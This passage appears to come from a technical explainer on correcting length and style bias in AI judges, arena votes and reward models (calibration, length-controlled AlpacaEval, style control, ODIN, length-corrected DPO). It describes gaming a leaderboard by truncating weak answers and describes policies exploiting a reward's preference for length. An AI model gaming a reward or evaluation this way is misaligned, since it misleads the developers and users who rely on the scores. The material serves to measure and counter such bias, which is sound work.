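These figures are averages over many sample sizes and shares of gold labels. Calibration removed most of the error in the average scores. Including length did not reduce that error further, but it did help with ranking. The evidence is modest because five setups make only ten pairs, and one of those pairs is the same model run twice with different random seeds. The experiment also can't detect any preference that GPT-4.1-nano shares with GPT-5.

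A calibration can predict gold labels well without estimating the bias correctly. In the version of the worked example where longer answers are better, the best prediction of quality is about 0.78s − 0.44L. Dividing 0.44 by 0.78 gives an implied length bias of 0.56, which is lower than the true 0.65. If the labeler's scores also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 2, the best prediction becomes 0.18s + 0.13L. The coefficient on length is now positive, even though the labeler overvalues length as much as before, because the score is so unreliable that length itself is useful evidence of quality. This prediction is fine for estimating the average quality of a fixed set of answers, but it would be a risky reward for a policy that can choose how much to write. The error regression would still give 0.65, with a larger standard error of about 0.10.

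### Two-way choices

Most labelers choose between two answers instead of scoring each one, so there is no score from which to subtract the gold label. The logistic version works with log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley–Terry model adds up scores. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that an AI judge and a person respond to the same underlying preference h between answers A and B, and that the judge's log-odds z for choosing B also shift with the difference in features Δf:

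z = βh + γΔf

β allows the judge to be more or less decisive than people, and γ is the judge's bias relative to people. Rearranging gives h = (z − γΔf)/β. To estimate β and γ, Maia Polo and colleagues first obtain the judge's probability of each verdict, either from the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs or by asking it for 50 verdicts and counting. They convert these probabilities to log-odds, then run a logistic regression of the human choices on z and Δf. With coefficients w₁ on z and w₂ on Δf, the bias is γ = −w₂/w₁. An ordinal version of the regression handles ties and ratings on a five-point scale.

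They applied this to six AI judges, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and about 2,800 rated answers from BigGen Bench. They started with 47 features and merged the correlated ones. The length coefficient was negative for all six judges on both datasets, so the judges favored shorter answers than people did. On Chatbot Arena it ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for GPT-4.1-nano. The judges also favored bold text more than people did, with coefficients between 0.25 and 0.77. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in AlpacaEval, also favored shorter answers.

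Subtracting a bonus for length, as is usual, would make these judges worse if the aim is to imitate people. Maia Polo and colleagues make this point against Dubois and colleagues and suggest that the two studies disagree because one analyzes individual judgments and the other compares whole models.

The result is weaker because the human choices are ordinary votes and ratings, not gold labels. If people prefer long answers that contain errors, an accurate judge will look biased toward brevity. The method also predicts human choices, so it has the problem described above. The formula for z assumes that the judge's preferences contain no noise, so if a judge tracks human taste only loosely and people like long answers, w₂ will be positive and γ negative even when the judge overvalues length. This would fit the pattern in which the small GPT-4.1-nano appeared to favor brevity most and GPT-4.1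 least. Maia Polo and colleagues advise caution because omitted features can distort the coefficients and the data don't come from an experiment.

Their method did improve the judges' predictions of human choices, even with 20 to 320 human labels. Most of that improvement came from adjusting the judges' probabilities without using any features, which agrees with what Landesberg and Narayan found for errors in average scores.

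### Which answers should get gold labels?

The simplest way to choose which answers get gold labels is to sample them at random. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) gives the general requirement that every document have a known, non-zero probability of selection. A developer can therefore gold-label very long answers at five times the rate of others, then give each of them a fifth of the weight in the regression. Picking answers because they look suspicious doesn't work, since their probability of selection is unknown.

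A gold sample is needed even when the cheap labels are highly accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 90% of the cheap labels were correct, but a regression that treated them as the truth produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the right answer only 40% of the time, because the errors were correlated with the variable under study. Egami and colleagues also warn that a correction based only on a fitted model is reliable only if the model has the right form. If the sampling probabilities for the gold labels are known, one can correct an average without that assumption, which is a separate use of gold labels.

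Calibration is especially sensitive to an unrepresentative sample. In a separate test with two-way choices, Landesberg and Narayan varied how often the first answer won in the calibration sample, while it won about 51% of the time in the test data. A sample with 30% wins lowered the estimated win rate by 0.14, and one with 70% raised it by 0.14. A method based on the judge's error rates stayed within 0.007 of the truth on average. But when the calibration sample matched the test data, calibration was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 against 0.032 for the error-rate method.

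### How many gold labels are enough?

For a single feature, the standard error of the estimated bias is roughly

SE = σᵤ / (σ_f · √n)

where σᵤ is the standard deviation of the unexplained error, σ_f is that of the feature and n is the number of gold labels. In the worked example, 100 gold labels would give a standard error of 0.048 instead of 0.024. So would 400 gold labels on answers whose lengths vary only half as much. A sample that includes enough very short and very long answers is therefore worth more than a bigger one in which all answers are about the same length.

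A correction is guesswork outside the range of the gold-labeled sample. A straight line subtracts more for every extra word, even if the labeler's bias stops growing. The rising curve that Landesberg and Narayan use stays flat beyond the last gold label. They recommend reporting rankings, not absolute scores, when too many answers fall outside the range.

The corrected scores inherit the uncertainty of the regression, which standard software doesn't account for. Boe and colleagues found that the ordinary standard error was 11% too small in the potassium study. With few gold labels the problem can be much worse. In tests by Landesberg and Narayan, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value between 15% and 52% of the time. Both studies use the bootstrap to address this. They draw a new sample from the data with replacement, repeat the whole procedure including the regression,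 and measure how much the result varies over a thousand or more repetitions. Landesberg and Narayan also added the average leftover error on the gold sample to each estimate, and coverage rose to about 95%.

Checking an existing correction on a new model takes fewer labels than fitting one. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 gold labels for each new model, to test whether the average leftover error is zero. Their calibration passed this test for three of the models but failed for one instructed to give bad, confusing answers. Its calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Passing the test doesn't rule out errors that cancel, such as too much credit for long answers and too little for short ones.

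### The shape of the bias

The worked example assumes that each extra unit of length adds the same bonus. Real labelers may care about the difference between 50 and 150 words but hardly notice the difference between 1,050 and 1,150. Suppose the bonus rises by 0.65 between the average length and one standard deviation above it, then stays flat. Subtracting 0.65 per standard deviation would take 1.95 from an answer three standard deviations above average, which is three times the bonus it received.

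Dubois and colleagues deal with this by passing the standardized length difference through tanh, which is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Splines, which join several short curves, let the data determine the shape but need more gold labels. If a developer wants to use a transformed score, Boe and colleagues' guidance implies fitting the calibration on the transformed scale, since transforming a prediction afterwards generally gives the wrong average. Plotting the leftover error against length for the held-out gold labels will often reveal a poor fit.

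The bias can also differ between tasks. If it is 1.2 for casual conversation and 0.1 for programming questions, with equally many of each and the same spread of lengths, the regression estimates the average, 0.65. Subtracting that leaves nearly half of the bias in the conversations and penalizes long programming answers by 0.55. Adding the product of length and task type to the regression allows a different slope for each task. Maia Polo and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between judges and people on technical prompts, which suggests that the gap arises mainly in more subjective conversations. But splitting the data left fewer prompts in each group, so they may have missed a smaller difference. Estimating separate slopes for ten task types with the same precision takes roughly ten times as many gold labels.

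### Errors in the gold labels

Random errors in the gold labels become part of u, the unexplained part of the error, so they make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Boe and colleagues rely on the same fact when they use urine samples, which measure potassium intake with random error but without bias. If the gold labels in the worked example had random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error from 400 labels would grow from 0.024 to 0.055. Reducing it to 0.024 again would take about 2,200 labels.

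A bias that the gold labels share with the labeler is more serious. If the experts who make the gold labels overvalue length by 0.2 per standard deviation, the regression estimates the labeler's bias as 0.45 instead of 0.65. Testing on held-out gold labels can't reveal the shortfall because they have the same bias.

Projects often have a few labels from experts and more from ordinary annotators. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, show how to combine them. Two annotators label each answer in the gold sample, and an expert decides a random part of the cases. A model trained on the expert's decisions predicts, from the annotators' labels and other information, the probability p that the expert would call an answer good. Each answer in the gold sample then gets the value

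m = p + (V/ρ)(A − p)

where V is 1 if the expert judged the answer and 0 otherwise, ρ is the probability of sending it to the expert, and A is the expert's verdict, 1 for good and 0 for bad. Suppose the model gives 100 answers a p of 0.9, but the expert would call only 80 of them good. The expert sees a quarter of them and approves 20 out of 25. The average of m is then exactly 0.8. Individual values can look absurd, such as −2.7 for an answer the expert rejects, but m is right on average, so it can replace the gold label in the error regression.

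In simulations and in tests on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, provided the annotators' labels contained useful information. It treats the expert's verdict as correct by definition and requires that every answer have some chance of reaching the expert, including those on which the annotators agree. Many projects send only disagreements to an expert, but two annotators who both like long answers will usually agree about them.

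## How do length-controlled win rates and style control work?

Public leaderboards use regression to correct the scores of models rather than single answers. They fit the regression to the labels themselves, while the method in the previous section fits it to the labels' errors. The coefficients therefore show what labelers prefer, but not how much of that preference is a mistake. Because this approach needs no gold labels, the leaderboards can correct the scores of more than a hundred models.

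### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions represent what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers, giving the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

AlpacaEval's designers randomized the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because people had shown similar biases in the data the designers analyzed. This was a problem once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, since developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers wordier.

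Dubois and colleagues therefore asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with one term for the model, one for length and one for the instruction. For model m, baseline b and instruction x,

P(judge prefers m) = σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δlength / SD) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

Here θ is a model's general strength. Δlength is the length of the model's answer minus the baseline's, SD is the standard deviation of this difference, and φ is the weight on length. γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly a model's results depend on that difficulty.

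Dubois and colleagues used nearly 100,000 judgments of about 120 models to estimate fewer than 1,200 parameters. They first estimated the difficulties from all models together. They then fitted θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores.

To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the prediction over all instructions:

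LC win rate = 100 · averageₓ σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

Suppose that on one instruction the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, φ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the model's chance of winning is σ(0.36), or 59%. Removing the length term gives a corrected chance of σ(−0.4), or 40%. If the answer were three standard deviations longer, the uncorrected chance would rise only to 64%, because tanh levels off, and the corrected chance would still be 40%.

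The corrected win rate keeps two properties of the ordinary win rate. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, so if m beats b 40% of the time, b beats m 60% of the time. When a model is compared with itself, every term is zero, so the win rate is 50%. The fitted terms also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, even though each has been compared only with the baseline.

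### How well did the correction work?

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be as concise as possible or to answer in as much detail as possible.

| Model | Win rate, concise → detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |
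| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 12.8% | 15.8% → 22.0% |

On average, the normalized standard deviation of win rates across concise, ordinary and detailed answers fell from about 25% to 10%. The gap nearly disappeared for Mixtral but only shrank from 15 percentage points to 12 for Claude 2.1. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it grew slightly in percentage points, though it shrank in proportion to the win rate. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality, because a concise answer can leave out something useful.

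The correction also changed the leaderboard. Before it, a model from the company Snorkel, which generated 16 answers and kept the best, had a win rate of 34.9%, while Claude 3 Opus had 29.0% with answers just over half as long. After the correction, Claude 3 Opus had 40.4% and the Snorkel model had 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. In general, proprietary models gained and open models trained on human feedback lost the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

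They checked the new ranking against Chatbot Arena's. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test of the improvement gave p = 0.07, so the evidence for it is only suggestive.

Dubois and colleagues called the Arena's votes a "silver standard" and used them only for this check, not to fit the regression. They noted that internet users may care more about surface features than about whether an answer is true. The Arena's ranking also did not correct for style at the time. The higher correlation suggests that AlpacaEval had rewarded length more than Arena voters did, but both could still reward it too much. The comparison with voters is also uncertain, because Maia Polo and colleagues later found that GPT-4 Turbo favors shorter answers than people do when it judges individual pairs.

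### Cheating by truncation, and two simpler corrections

A developer can raise the corrected win rate by shortening a model's bad answers, because the regression then attributes their losses to length. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. They kept the answers that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length, and cut the others to a few characters.

The truncated answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7%. Their length-controlled win rate was 25.9% without the safeguard and 12.2% with the mild penalty on φ. The safeguard therefore removes most of the undeserved gain, but the score is still more than three times the ordinary win rate. This particular attack wouldn't have helped, though, because every intact version of GPT-4 near the top of the leaderboard had a length-controlled win rate of at least 30%.

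Other people had suggested two simpler corrections. The first, the length-balanced win rate, averages the model's win rate on instructions where its answer was longer than the baseline's with its win rate on instructions where its answer was shorter. A model that writes more than the baseline on 800 of the 805 instructions would get half of its score from the other five. This makes the score unstable, and a developer can easily manipulate it by doing well on a handful of answers in the smaller group.

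The length-normalized win rate divides the ordinary win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length. It is simple and works surprisingly well, but it isn't a real win rate, because if one model gets 40% against another, the second doesn't necessarily get 60% against the first.

| Method | Variation between concise, ordinary and detailed answers | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Percentage points gained by truncation |
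|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

Dubois and colleagues chose the length-controlled version because it did best on the first two measures and is easier to interpret. The length-normalized version is better if truncation is the main worry.

### What if longer answers are better?

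One objection is that extra length can make an answer better, so a comparison at equal length removes some of the credit that longer answers deserve.

Dubois and colleagues reply that they are estimating a direct effect. In their causal diagram, replacing the baseline with another model affects the judge's preference directly, through the quality of the answer, and indirectly, through its length. The length-controlled win rate deliberately leaves out the indirect effect, including any benefits of length. They acknowledge that this assumes the reader wants a comparison at equal length.

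That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't suit every use of a leaderboard. Someone choosing a model to answer tax questions will get its answers at the length it normally writes. If its longer answers are more complete, the equal-length comparison will understate how useful it is. The correction makes more sense for a developer who wants to know whether a new training method improved the content or only made the answers longer.

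The reply also works only if the regression estimates the direct effect correctly, which requires that nothing unmeasured affects both an answer's length and the judge's opinion of it. Reasoning, for example, affects both. If a model works through a math problem step by step, its answer is longer and more likely to be right. The regression then attributes part of the reasoning's effect to length, and the correction removes that part.

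The model term prevents a cruder version of this mistake. Dubois and colleagues estimate φ from how a model's results vary across instructions with the length of its answers relative to the baseline's. A model that is equally better on every instruction keeps that advantage in θ, even if it also writes more than the baseline. But padding that adds the same length to every answer would be hard for the regression to detect, because its effect looks just like general strength.

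### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, the research group LMSYS, which started Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes a Bradley–Terry regression with four additional features: the length of the answer in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. For a vote between models A and B,

P(A wins) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

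β is the strength of a model, which determines its place in the ranking. Each z is the difference in one feature between the two answers, and γ is the effect of that feature on the vote. As in AlpacaEval, the corrected ranking leaves out the style terms, which amounts to comparing the models as if their answers had the same style. But all models share the same four γ coefficients, whereas AlpacaEval has a separate length coefficient for each model.

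LMSYS measures each difference relative to the total,

z = normalized (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. Before normalization, the difference between 40 and 20 tokens is 0.33, while the difference between 520 and 500 is only 0.02.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
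| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters much more than formatting. If the normalized differences are in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal opponent would win 56% of the time. An answer that instead had one standard deviation more lists would win only 51% of the time.

The coefficients also show omitted-variable bias in real data. When the regression leaves out length, the coefficient on lists is 0.111, more than three times its value when length is included. Answers with many lists tend to be long, so the regression attributes part of length's effect to lists. Features that LMSYS didn't measure can bias the coefficients in the same way.

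| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini shared sixth place before the correction but were far apart after it. On difficult prompts, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to a tie for first and GPT-4o mini down from fourth to eleventh. Style appears to explain a good part of why GPT-4o mini had ranked so high and Claude so low, which many users had wondered about.

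LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and that step-by-step reasoning, for example, could make an answer both longer and better. It planned randomized trials of length and formatting to address this. These trials could measure how much each feature changes people's votes, but not how much of that change is justified.

### Tone and emojis

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added each answer's emoji count and tone to the Arena's regression. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

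Voters slightly preferred cheerful answers. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. The coefficient for length was much larger, at 0.238, almost the same as the year before. When Chen and colleagues removed length and formatting from the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042, presumably because cheerful answers also tend to be longer or more formatted.

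Very positive answers won 64% of the votes against neutral ones. That figure probably overstates the effect of tone, because it doesn't account for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to requests such as "Roast me".

The coefficient for emojis was practically zero (−0.004). By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred the version with emojis in otherwise identical pairs, though people did not judge those pairs.

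When the regression included tone, emojis and the four earlier features, Claude 3.7 rose in the ranking, while Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental, a version of Meta's Llama 4, fell.

### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, which sells data for training and testing models, started its own leaderboard in 2025. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) explains how the company collects votes from people already using its chat application. The application occasionally shows a user two answers, one from the model they have been talking to and one from another model. The user can choose either answer or rate both as good or both as bad.

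Length had a large effect here too. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These figures don't correct for differences between the models.

Scale AI's regression includes the differences in token count, number of formatting elements and loading time. It also has a term for the model already in the conversation, in case users favor what they are used to.

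| Model | No style control | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when Scale AI controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 often returned text without formatting and rose four places when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone.

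Surprisingly, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says that an unmeasured factor might also explain the preference. Slower answers may simply be better. The thinking versions of Claude, which reason before answering, were slower than the ordinary versions and did better on difficult prompts. If extra thinking time improves answers, controlling for loading time removes some of the credit a model deserves for better answers, just as controlling for length can.

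### What do the leaderboards control for now?

Length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects only for length, although Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression could include other features.

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now a company called Arena, still publishes rankings with style control. The code it released as LMArena, *Arena-Rank*, controls for style by adding features to the Bradley–Terry model. In *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises a public record of all changes in method since July 2025, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists two important ones up to October 2026.

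In August 2025, Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the default for its search leaderboard. Style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat answers, and Arena wanted to study these effects before correcting for them.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes that it collected by interrupting some ordinary chats and asking users to compare two randomly chosen models. This new source of votes introduced two biases that the existing style features couldn't correct. Users favored the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation had an advantage. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

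The record contains no entry that adds tone or emojis, and no sign that the standard ranking corrects for tone. Chen and colleagues had said that sentiment control would soon be available in every category, and Arena could have added it before the record began.

### What unmeasured style leaves in the rankings

None of these regressions includes confident tone. The sentiment scale doesn't measure it either, because it runs from angry or dismissive to enthusiastic. An answer that calmly states that water boils at 85 °C on Everest is neutral on this scale, and so is one that calmly gives about 70 °C and adds that the exact figure depends on the weather. If both have the same length and formatting, the correction changes nothing, so voters who trust the more confident answer will raise the rank of the model that wrote it, even when the answer is wrong.

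A judge may also prefer its own writing for reasons that nobody has measured. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the AlpacaEval answers. Mistral Large had a length-controlled win rate of 45.5% when it judged itself, but 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus. Not all of this difference is self-preference, since Mistral Large also gave every other model a higher win rate against the baseline than the other two judges did. All three judges ranked the models in the same order.

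These leftover preferences matter more if developers optimize for the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies privately tested models on the Arena and published only selected scores. It also found that proprietary developers had much better access to Arena data than open-source ones, and argued that this allowed them to overfit to the leaderboard. Testing several versions of a model and publishing the best is best-of-n selection with voters in place of a reward model. If the versions differ in some style that voters like and the regression doesn't include, the version with the most of that style is likely to win.

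Developers do tailor models to voters, as Meta did with Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025). The model was one of those that fell when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone together, though they don't say how much of the fall was due to tone.

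Scale AI says it will not share the votes behind its rankings and will wait at least 60 days before sharing similar data. Arena still lets companies test several versions of an unreleased model anonymously, and it shares conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. When a company releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct the score of a version that was lucky in testing, but not of one that won because voters like its tone, since they will still like it after the release.

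## How can a reward model be trained to separate length from quality?

The leaderboards correct scores after the votes are in. A developer who wants to train a policy on labelers' choices can act earlier and build the correction into the reward model. In *ODIN* (2024), Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues introduced a reward model that gives every answer two scores, one meant to capture length and the other quality. They discarded the length score before training the policy. (The name comes from the Norse god who gave up an eye for wisdom.)

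### ODIN's two heads

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer. The language model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, h, called a representation. The final layer, or head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. ODIN puts two heads on the same representation, with weights W_Q for quality and W_L for length:

r_Q = W_Q · h and r_L = W_L · h

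The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores, r_Q + r_L. By itself, this would make ODIN no different from an ordinary reward model, because two linear heads added together are the same as one linear head with weights W_Q + W_L. A length loss gives the heads different jobs:

length loss = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Here ρ is the correlation over the answers in a training batch, with length counted in tokens. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with token length and the length score is perfectly correlated with token length.

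ODIN also adds an orthogonality loss, |W_Q · W_L|, which is zero when the two sets of weights are at right angles, so that the heads draw on different directions in the representation. Right angles alone wouldn't make the scores uncorrelated, because the numbers in h can be correlated with each other. The full loss is

ranking loss + λ_L · (length loss for chosen answers + length loss for rejected answers) + λ_O · |W_Q · W_L|

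Setting both constants to 1 worked well without much tuning.

Setting every weight in W_Q to zero would reduce both the quality score's correlation with length and the orthogonality loss to zero without separating length from quality. The quality score would be zero for every answer, and only the length head would contribute to the prediction. ODIN prevents this with weight normalization, which rescales each head's weights so that they can't all shrink to zero.

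### How well did it work?

The researchers trained ODIN on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They built it on Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model. Labelers preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

| Reward model | Rank correlation of score with length (Kendall's τ) | Validation accuracy | Accuracy when labelers preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when labelers preferred the shorter answer |
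|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, without orthogonality loss | −0.04 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN, complete | 0.01 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

A τ of 0.42 means that the ordinary reward model gives the longer of two randomly chosen answers the higher score about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for ODIN. Accuracy here is agreement with labelers who may favor length themselves, so ODIN's 0.9-point drop could mean that it reproduces less of their bias, has lost some useful information, or both.

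ODIN does less well in the last two columns than on correlation. When labelers preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still scored the longer one higher more than half of the time. Some of this may be justified if longer answers in OpenAssistant are better on average. But even with a correlation near zero, length can still affect how a reward model ranks two answers to the same prompt.

Suppose two answers about boiling water have 50 and 100 words, and two answers about taxes have 450 and 500. A reward model scores the boiling-water answers 0 and 1 and the tax answers −0.125 and 0.875. The correlation between score and length across the four answers is exactly zero, yet the longer answer to each question scores higher. The Bradley–Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so the reward model can subtract the same amount from every score on a prompt that calls for long answers without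 changing the loss. It is unclear how much of ODIN's low correlation arose this way.

The more important test is how well the reward model trains a policy. The researchers trained policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax, and had GPT-4 compare their answers to 300 open-ended prompts with Vicuna's. Because GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, they ran each method with many settings and recorded its best score at each average length. From 210 tokens upward, ODIN's policies scored higher at every length than those from the ordinary reward model, even though the latter were tuned more extensively, including with length penalties and limits on the reward. Vicuna's own answers averaged 220 tokens.

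A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token while the policy trains. It improved on the ordinary reward model, but less than ODIN did. It can remove only a linear effect of length, and the right amount to subtract changes as the policy's answers change. The researchers had limited computing power and ran fewer experiments with the penalty, so a better setting may exist.

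Eight college students also compared policies with similar average answer lengths on 60 prompts. They preferred ODIN's answers in every comparison, by a wider margin at greater lengths. They had been told to value brevity and mark down needless detail, which may have favored ODIN even at similar lengths.

The researchers also tested ODIN on four benchmarks with known answers, where scores don't depend on a judge's taste. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, ODIN's policy scored 34.6% at an average length of 230 tokens, against 33.9% with the ordinary reward model and 32.7% for Vicuna. Scores on the other three hardly changed. The researchers say ODIN's policies did better at every length, but at 260 tokens the ordinary policy was slightly ahead on two of the four benchmarks. ODIN seems to have made answers less wordy without making them less accurate, a more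 modest result than GPT-4's comparisons suggest.

### Would the method correct perfect labels?

ODIN uses no gold labels, so it can't measure how much of the labelers' preference for length is a mistake. Its length loss treats the whole preference as a mistake.

In the earlier example, true quality has a correlation of 0.3 with length. Even if the labelers make no errors, a quality head that matches true quality exactly incurs a penalty of 0.3. To avoid the penalty, the head has to score answers by q − 0.3L instead, which lowers its correlation with true quality from 1 to 0.95 even though the labels needed no correction.

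Suppose ODIN's two heads together reproduced the score of the biased labeler from that example, and the length head measured length perfectly. ODIN would then overcorrect by exactly as much as a regression of the raw scores on length.

A developer with a gold set could replace |ρ(r_Q, length)| with |ρ(r_Q − g, length)| on the gold-labeled answers, where g is the gold label on the same scale as r_Q. A quality head that matched true quality would then receive no penalty, however strongly quality and length were related.

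*One Bias After Another* (2026) similarly aims to remove the effect of length when correctness is held fixed, without making rewards neutral to length in general. The test uses grade-school math questions, whose known solutions serve as gold labels. Each question has a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

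### A length term in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model to add a second head to. Instead, the policy implies a reward, β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), which is high for answers that training has made more likely. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) derives a way to correct this implicit reward for length.

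They add a charge of α for each token to the usual training objective. If |y| is the length of answer y, the best policy becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β)

Solving this for r gives β · log(π/π₀) + α|y|, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to it compete. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

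loss = −log σ( β · log(π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

If the preferred answer is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from the pair. At the start of training with α = 0.01, a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter has about 2.7 times as much influence as one whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer.

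The method assumes that labelers overrate a response by the same amount, α, for each token it contains. This α corresponds to the length coefficient in a regression of labelers' errors, so one could estimate it from gold labels. Park and colleagues instead tried several values.

They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (80 tokens against 76 for dialogue, 38 against 35 for summaries), but ordinary direct preference optimization still produced answers about twice as long on average. With the length term, answers stayed much closer in length to the starting model's. Among policies with similar average lengths, those with the length term and a weaker KL penalty won almost 20% more often on dialogue and almost 15% more often on summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

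In one dialogue experiment, the ordinary policy nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), and its win rate peaked at that point. The policy with the length term kept improving over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary training quickly exploits length and then fails to learn harder features of quality.

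They also found that the correction doesn't necessarily hold for the policy's own answers. On answers from the preference data, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, and sometimes a negative one. On answers that the trained policies wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward, and the length bias was significant at every α they tested. ODIN's near-zero correlation was also measured on a fixed set of test answers, so it may not hold for the longer answers a policy can learn to write.

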